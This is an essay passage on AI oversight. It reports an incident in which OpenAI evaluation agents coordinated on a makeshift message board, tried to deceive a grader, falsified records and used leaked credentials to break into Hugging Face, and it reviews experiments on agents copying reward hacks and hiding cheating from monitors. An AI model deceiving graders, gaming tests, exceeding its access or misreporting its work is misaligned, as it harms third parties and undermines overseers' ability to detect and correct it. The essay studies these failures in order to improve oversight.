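In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym on several models, mainly an unreleased research model. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators and reported these counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

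OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* give this sequence:

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it in a store of software packages that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes, and the store became a message board.
- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board, and some forbidden internet access.
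- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **4–7 July:** The agents' heavy activity brought down the store. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and the evaluations resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new board in the same store by a different method.
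- **10–13 July:** Agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to start breaking in.
- **19–21 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced this the next day.

Hugging Face had already detected the break-in on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by autonomous agents but doesn't identify the model behind them. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for internal systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

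The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read in a paper about ExploitGym that the grader also checked how an agent obtained its flag, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader.

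OpenAI has since locked away the research model and isolated its test environments more strictly. It also uses AI monitors to read the reasoning of its most capable agents during training and testing. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The company is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and set up alerts that reach staff within minutes.

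OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This test favors the monitors, because the company improved them after studying this incident. Detection was also only part of the problem, because people at OpenAI saw the board twice before July but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about it, and the correction came too late, as it did with the overheated vat.

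### Emergence or poor configuration?

The agents divided up the work. Some looked for credentials and others for flaws, and one assigned tasks to hundreds of others. They invented mailboxes, rules for reserving shared tools and, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, a system of signatures. This organisation was a property of the group rather than of any single agent, and nobody at OpenAI had planned it, so it was both emergent in the plain sense and a case of self-organisation. The details were probably weakly emergent too, since nobody seems to have been able to work them out without running the agents.

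The group could also do things that no member could do alone. An agent normally can't learn how its answer is graded, because it stops running once it submits. Some agents arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had stopped, although this put their own tasks at risk and could help only other agents.

But OpenAI had created the conditions by giving agents impossible tasks, letting them share a store and a set of credentials, switching off safeguards that its customers' agents have, and not monitoring its own agents' reasoning. As in Perrow's normal accidents, each fault was fairly ordinary. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software of its commercial products, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

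Training had also prepared the individual agents. It had sometimes rewarded them for probing their surroundings, and Redwood Research suggests that models trained to work with subordinate agents may learn to comply with and copy their peers in general.

It is harder to say how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were a small and probably unusual minority. Among the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. This resembles the cascade in group A, but the agents may have joined because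 they had seen a method work, whether or not others were using it. One agent mentioned in its reasoning both that the task was impossible and that its peers were "doing it".

### Vaid's experiments

Investigators can't rerun the episode with one thing changed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made such changes in 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the designs and predictions before collecting the data. The experiments covered six leading models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round.

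Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, where code that had passed the visible tests was usually labeled "accepted".

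The main results come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a cheat as accepted | 94% |
| Record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer has rejected nearly every cheat in the record | 34% |
| New problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
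| New problem with an empty record, after an earlier empty record | 32% |

Approval clearly mattered, because agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was marked as accepted in the record. But most agents also copied a cheat that was automatically labeled as rejected, so they probably also learned from the record how to pass the test.

Some of the cheating in teams had little to do with teammates. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

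Models also differed greatly. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These results don't establish a ranking of companies, because *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found, according to Vaid, that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. That paper also reports that cheating can pass between agents through shared memory and written plans, and that a system that assigns tasks can come to favour the agents that cheat.

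To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and showed each agent the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

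The label experiments are strong evidence that what agents see in the record causes them to cheat, because nothing else differed between the conditions. The neighbour comparison is weaker evidence, because Vaid chose where the first cheat appeared but not where later ones did.

The experiments don't show how often cheating spreads in commercial use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem that no agent could complete honestly. A company whose tests are correct gives its agents much less reason to cheat. Still, Vaid used ordinary released models and told them not to cheat, so the effect doesn't require special training or malicious instructions. The unsolved tasks in ExploitGym show that companies sometimes give agents work they can't complete.

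### What reduced the spread

The most effective remedy was for an honest agent to post a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. Warnings worked much better before the system had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied an accepted one. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when the honest agents were silent.

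Changing how agents were connected had less certain effects. In networks with random links, 34 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 26 per cent where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Limiting what one agent passed to the next looked more promising. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39 per cent cheated on the new problem if the predecessor had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if it hadn't. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but didn't test this.

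Vaid planted the agents that gave warnings. In the Hugging Face episode, some agents refused to take part and a few objected on the board, but Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one.

### Are regulators examining the wrong thing?

A 2026 essay in Social Europe argues that the European Union's AI Act concentrates on individual models, much as regulators before the financial crisis concentrated on individual banks. An agent that passes its tests can still contribute to dangerous behaviour by a group, just as a solvent bank can contribute to a financial collapse. The essay therefore recommends that governments look at whole systems of agents and at the incentives of the companies that build them.

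Vaid's results support the main point, since a model that cheated 7 per cent of the time alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. But they also show why regulators should keep testing single models. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule whatever its teammates did, so the choice of model mattered as much as the group. In most of these experiments, a single live agent read a record that Vaid had prepared, and a regulator could cheaply test one agent with simulated teammates in the same way.

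Such a test would not have revealed the organisation that 1,200 agents built up over several days, and here the comparison with banks is most useful. But the Hugging Face episode is a poor example of harmless parts adding up to a harmful whole, because on 8 May, before the board existed, an agent with an impossible task had already tried on its own to get round its internet restrictions.

### Is AI becoming feral?

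In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez call a technology feral if it was once tame, slipped out of control and became worse than wild, like imported goats that destroyed island vegetation. They warn that trying to control such a system can make it more dangerous, and that a hurried repair may only move the unwanted behaviour somewhere harder to see.

OpenAI's repair in early July fits the warning about displacement. The agents rebuilt their board within days, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they then coordinated more aggressively. But this doesn't show that the repair made matters worse, because nobody knows what the agents would have done without it. The repair also closed a security hole without dealing with the board. The attack on Hugging Face ended soon after people applied more control, though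 many agents had stopped running on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

There is better evidence that a badly aimed check can backfire. Vaid found that 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Vaid also cites a 2025 study in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised models during training when a monitor detected cheating in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. At OpenAI, agents that already had the flags kept working on deception because they mistakenly believed the grader was stricter, and some learned to falsify parts of their own records.

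These cases are evidence against particular checks, while Vaid's warnings and reversed acceptances show that other interventions help. Ravetz and colleagues don't recommend giving up control either. They want people to take weak signals seriously, listen to critics, rehearse unlikely scenarios and make changes that they can monitor and reverse. This is regulation in the sense of measuring and correcting, with more attention to surprises. OpenAI had such signals in late May and on 27 June but let the evaluation continue.

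## Can people oversee what they cannot predict?

The OpenAI staff who traced the agents' activity to a message board in June needed to recognise how serious it was and stop the run. Neither step required them to have predicted the activity. This suggests that people can oversee a system whose behaviour surprises them, provided they notice the behaviour in time and understand what it means. Two well-known arguments lead to the opposite conclusion.

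### The case that they cannot

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the common rule that it is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With most machines, we can use the operating manual to decide who is responsible. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

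Matthias thought that learning machines break this rule. He imagined a lift system in an office tower that learns from its traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The failure was not a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thought that good statistics do not help, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly does not rule out a particular failure.

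He added that people often can't supervise such machines, which may have more information than their operators or act too fast for them. He also thought that society would not give up the machines. That leaves a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias concludes too quickly that people lack control over a kind of event because nobody could predict a single instance of it. The manufacturer of his learning lifts can't know which executive will be stranded, but it knows that trial and error will strand somebody, and it could add a rule that no passenger waits more than five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. His lifts also keep learning in service, whereas most large language models keep the same weights while people use them, so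 testers can at least examine the model that users will get. The responsibility gap is more worrying when nobody foresaw even the kind of harm, or when several people each knew only part of what mattered.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology easily while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. When congestion and exhaust fumes became the greater problem, people had already arranged their towns and working lives around the car.

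Collingridge advised people who have to decide in ignorance to prefer options whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply; he did not conclude that control was impossible. His advice is more modest and easier to follow than Dupuy and Grinbaum's plan to steer by images of the future. A company can withdraw an AI model in a day, which nobody could do with the car, although withdrawal costs more as other businesses grow dependent on the model.

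### Control without a forecast

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group, and note that it still has no agreed definition. This was partly deliberate, because Roff and Moyes, in a paper for Article 36, used the word "meaningful" mainly to mark an idea that governments still had to define together. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists predictable technology among the elements that Roff and Moyes considered essential. No large language model would meet that requirement if it meant predicting every action.

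Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition that does not require such predictions. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility on which people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. For machines, this becomes two conditions:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
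- **Tracing:** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

A program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs shows how tracking can fail. Its answers were good, but it based them on the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

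Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow systems that work by probabilities if they are reliable enough for their purpose, and accept that people will have to set the threshold. They also allow that a system under meaningful human control can still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians to gain an advantage, the weapon is doing what the commander wants, and the commander is guilty.

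An example in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) shows what the conditions mean for an AI agent. The head of a research group lets an agent manage her email. Dozens of times an hour, it sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines requests. Each refusal of a meeting has a sensible reason, such as a full slot. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising them one of her most important duties.

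The agent fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to a reason that matters a great deal to her. She could find this out with a simple test, even if she cannot predict what the agent will do next Tuesday. If she sends it the same request from a student and from a salesman, each with long and short notice, she may find that its response depends on the notice and not on who is asking. Short notice would then be a misleading cue, like the snow in the wolf example.

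The tracing condition may fail too. She knows that her students will blame her, but she may not know that the agent treats short notice as a sign that a request is unimportant. The company that built it may know this and assume that customers check for themselves. Each then has only half of the understanding that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. Here the company could close the gap by telling her about the agent's habits, if it has found them.

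The two conditions require some prediction, though not a forecast of each action. Tracking has to hold across a wide variety of circumstances, including many that nobody has tested, so somebody needs good grounds to expect that the agent will keep responding to the right reasons. Passing a test like hers is not enough, because the model that misbehaved only when given a trigger phrase would have passed it.

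### Does starting a machine amount to controlling it?

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) offers a much simpler reason to think that people remain in control. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. Nobody intended the redesign, but Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything. In his view, they carried out a program that allowed them to adapt, and they would have done nothing if nobody had pressed the button.

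Some philosophers think the makers of autonomous machines are like parents, who stop being responsible for what their children do once the children have outgrown their control. Calderonio replies that an AI system never outgrows its need for someone to start it, however surprising its behaviour becomes. If a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person, the commander is still to blame, because he could have left it switched off and knew that such weapons make mistakes.

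His own example counts against him. The factory can't stop until it has finished the car or failed to, and he says the person at the button could neither foresee nor control the robots' improvisation. That person controls only whether the process begins, like someone who lights a firework. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that this is enough. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps to cause the result, but may have neither the information nor the options to influence it meaningfully.

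Calderonio's argument about responsibility is stronger. A drunk driver may be unable to steer but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive, and a commander can be responsible in the same way for choosing to launch an unreliable weapon. This also answers part of Matthias's argument, because the commander foresaw the kind of error, even if not the particular victim.

A start button can also give people real control if each run is short. Someone who has to press it once for every car can look at the first odd car and refuse to make a second. As with the overheated vat, control depends on how long people must wait before they can make the next correction. They have very few chances to refuse when an agent works for a week or starts other agents.

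### Whose control, and over what?

Scott Robbins, whose analysis Liu and Xu summarise, examined the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word, and each word leaves a choice open. The human might be the designer, the operator, the person affected or the government, and each needs control over different things. A radiologist may be able to correct a program's reading of an X-ray but has no say in which X-rays it learned from. A patient might want a say in whether the hospital uses the program at all. A machine could even meet the tracking condition by responding to human reasons with no person taking part in the decision.

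This is a fair complaint about the slogan, and a reason to doubt that putting a person in front of a screen is enough. It is less damaging to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who acknowledge that people must first settle whose reasons count. Their tracing condition also requires a real person, however well the machine behaves.

Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons often fail to pick out one best choice. Someone who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist may find that neither career is better and that the two aren't exactly equal. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages might negotiate or punish the leaders, and no calculation will give the correct balance between justice and order. A designer could give every reason a numerical weight so that the system always reaches an answer, but the designer would be inventing that precision.

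Tracing runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, and there are good reasons for choosing either. The doctor has to be able to explain the decision. If the system reports only that A is younger, that may be true and relevant, but it doesn't explain why A's youth outweighed everything in B's favour.

Kozlovski suggests that systems could detect close calls and pass them to a person, designers could borrow methods from rational choice theory, or philosophers could look for tests of control that don't depend on reasons. The problem also seems smaller if tracking reasons requires only an acceptable answer. When a student and a funder both want the owner's last free hour of the week, an agent that chooses either is responding to the owner's reasons, but one that gives the hour to a salesman is not. However, Kozlovski points out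 that an agent that hands back every close call could become much less useful if close calls are common.

### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues think that much of the work of oversight has to happen before an agent acts. If the head of the research group approved each email, she might as well write them herself. If she only looked at monthly totals, she would notice the neglected students too late. They propose "anticipatory oversight", in which she writes down the terms on which the agent works for her and keeps revising them. For her agent, these terms might include:

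- **Purposes:** Keep correspondence moving and protect time for research.
- **Limits:** Decline unsolicited requests from journalists if necessary, but never send out unpublished manuscripts.
- **Considerations:** Supervising students matters more than keeping the diary tidy.
- **Triggers for asking her:** Any request from a student that the agent would otherwise decline.

The agent then works on its own within these terms. Afterwards she looks for patterns in what it did, which may reveal commitments she had never thought to write down. She revises the terms and repeats the process. She has to say what she cares about and recognise when the results go against it, but she doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

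This is a reasonable reply to both sets of objections. The terms identify the person whose reasons count and base many of those reasons on her roles as a supervisor and an employee. When those reasons don't settle a choice, she can commit to a priority in advance or tell the agent to ask.

Baum and colleagues also use the terms to decide who must answer for harm. A person who set sensible terms and checked the agent's results still owes an explanation when something goes wrong, but she may not deserve blame. She may deserve blame if she wrote the terms carelessly or never read the records. If the agent ignored sound terms, the company that supplied it has to answer. Several people can each owe a full explanation for the same harm. Someone is then always answerable for harm within the scope of her role, which closes the answerability part of Matthias's responsibility gap but leaves open who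 should pay compensation.

Baum and colleagues admit that the written terms and regular inspections they propose can give the appearance of control when nobody is exercising it. The inspections also depend on accurate records, and they cite a test of working agents in which some reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They conclude that current systems don't seem to meet their conditions, and that people should put off using agents for high-risk work until the systems do. They also leave out groups of interacting agents, so their account does not yet cover a case like the Hugging Face episode.

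### How well people do it

People can fail to notice a problem, misjudge it, intervene too late, or hold the wrong person responsible for it. The evidence on each of these failures is discouraging, for different reasons.

Rare problems are hard to notice. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images, similar to baggage scans, for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Automation can make people even less watchful. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of important events, compared with only 59 per cent for students whose generally reliable aid failed to mention those events. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December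 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, so problems may also become harder to notice for reasons unrelated to attention.

Judging goes wrong when people trust the machine over their own eyes, a tendency known as automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

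| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts gave the right answer less than half the time after a bad suggestion. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight, because people most want to use AI where it outperforms them.

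A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still be useful. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should treat the output of a reliable system as one strong reason among others, and not as a replacement for their own. In practice they would normally follow it, but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
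- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- The reviewer knows something that the system probably didn't take into account.

A doctor who remembers that a patient recently had an operation can have good reason to question a scan result without being better at reading scans. Lange concedes that his approach is demanding in practice. It also cannot work without information. In 2020 a US official told the architect Eyal Weizman that an algorithm had identified him as a security threat, but the official said he did not know what had triggered it.

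Even a correct judgement may come too late. Drivers of partly automated cars need roughly 8 to 15 seconds to understand the traffic around them after the car asks them to take over. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels 220 to 420 metres in that time. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, the firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

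When people are held responsible for what a machine does, the blame can wrongly fall on whoever sat closest to it. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had not properly addressed its drivers' tendency to become complacent. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

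None of these studies tested people reviewing today's AI agents, so the percentages may not apply to that work. But the results do make it unreasonable to assume that a review works just because a person did it.

### The arithmetic of review

Even perfect reviewers would struggle to find a few harmful actions among many harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a week, 10 of them harmful. An automatic detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The reviewers have time to examine 500 actions, so they pick that many at random from the flagged ones.

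```
harmful actions flagged    0.90 × 10         = 9
harmless actions flagged   0.01 × 999,990    ≈ 10,000
harmful share of flags     9 / 10,009        ≈ 0.09%
average number found       500 × 9 / 10,009  ≈ 0.45
```

In most weeks, the reviewers would find no harmful actions. The detector is still very useful, because 500 actions chosen at random from the whole million would contain an average of 0.005 harmful ones, or about one every four years. But its false alarms far outnumber the harmful actions it flags. A detector that caught all 10 harmful actions would raise the average number found each week only from 0.45 to 0.50, while one that produced a tenth as many false alarms would raise it to about 4.5.

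The company can improve its oversight without a better detector or more staff. If the detector ranks its flags, the reviewers can start with the most suspicious. Narrower permissions help even more. Suppose the company restricts its agents so that only 20,000 of the million actions could do serious harm, and all 10 harmful ones are still among them. The detector then needs to check only those 20,000 and produces about 209 flags, all of which the reviewers can read.

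| Method | Harmful actions that reviewers see, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 500 random actions, no detector | 0.005 |
| 500 random flags | 0.45 |
| Top 500 flags, if the ranking puts 6 of the 9 there | 6 |
| All 209 flags, after narrowing permissions | 9 |

Reviewers can see a harmful action without recognising it. In the third row, about one action in a hundred is harmful, and Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 per cent of their targets when targets were about that rare. If the reviewers did no better, they would recognise about 4 of the 6.

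Reversibility limits the damage from harmful actions that reviewers find late, but it doesn't change how many they find. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup a week later, but they can't take back an email containing somebody's medical records. If the agents take only 300 irreversible actions a week, people can apply Collingridge's advice by approving each of these beforehand and using the other 200 reviews for the rest.

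The calculation treats the harmful actions as unrelated. If they share a cause, finding one may lead the reviewers to the others, so even a small sample could be more useful than the figure of 0.45 indicates. But a shared cause can also make the detector miss all of them.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

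These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 delays them until December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 does not require anyone to predict each output, so a system with emergent behaviour can comply. It covers noticing, judging and intervening, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The mammogram study gives reason to doubt that awareness will be enough. Ben Green (2022), who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He wants agencies to show that a form of oversight works before relying on it. Baum and colleagues argue that their anticipatory approach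 fits Article 14. They leave open whether an agent that fails their conditions would break the law, because the oversight the Act requires depends on the system's risks, autonomy and use.

Companies are also writing rules for the models themselves. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked around the rules instead. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide its model development from 2027. If models follow the code, people will be able to intervene more easily, but they will still have to notice that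 something is wrong.

Some harm will get past every check, as the tenth action does in the last row of the table. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Resilience is the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever its source. Hugging Face shut out the intruders without predicting their behaviour, having access to the model or knowing whose agents they were.

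Resilience complements oversight but can't replace it, because some harm is permanent. Resilience also shifts part of the work to people who had no say in taking the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had to repair its own systems after an evaluation that another company chose to run.
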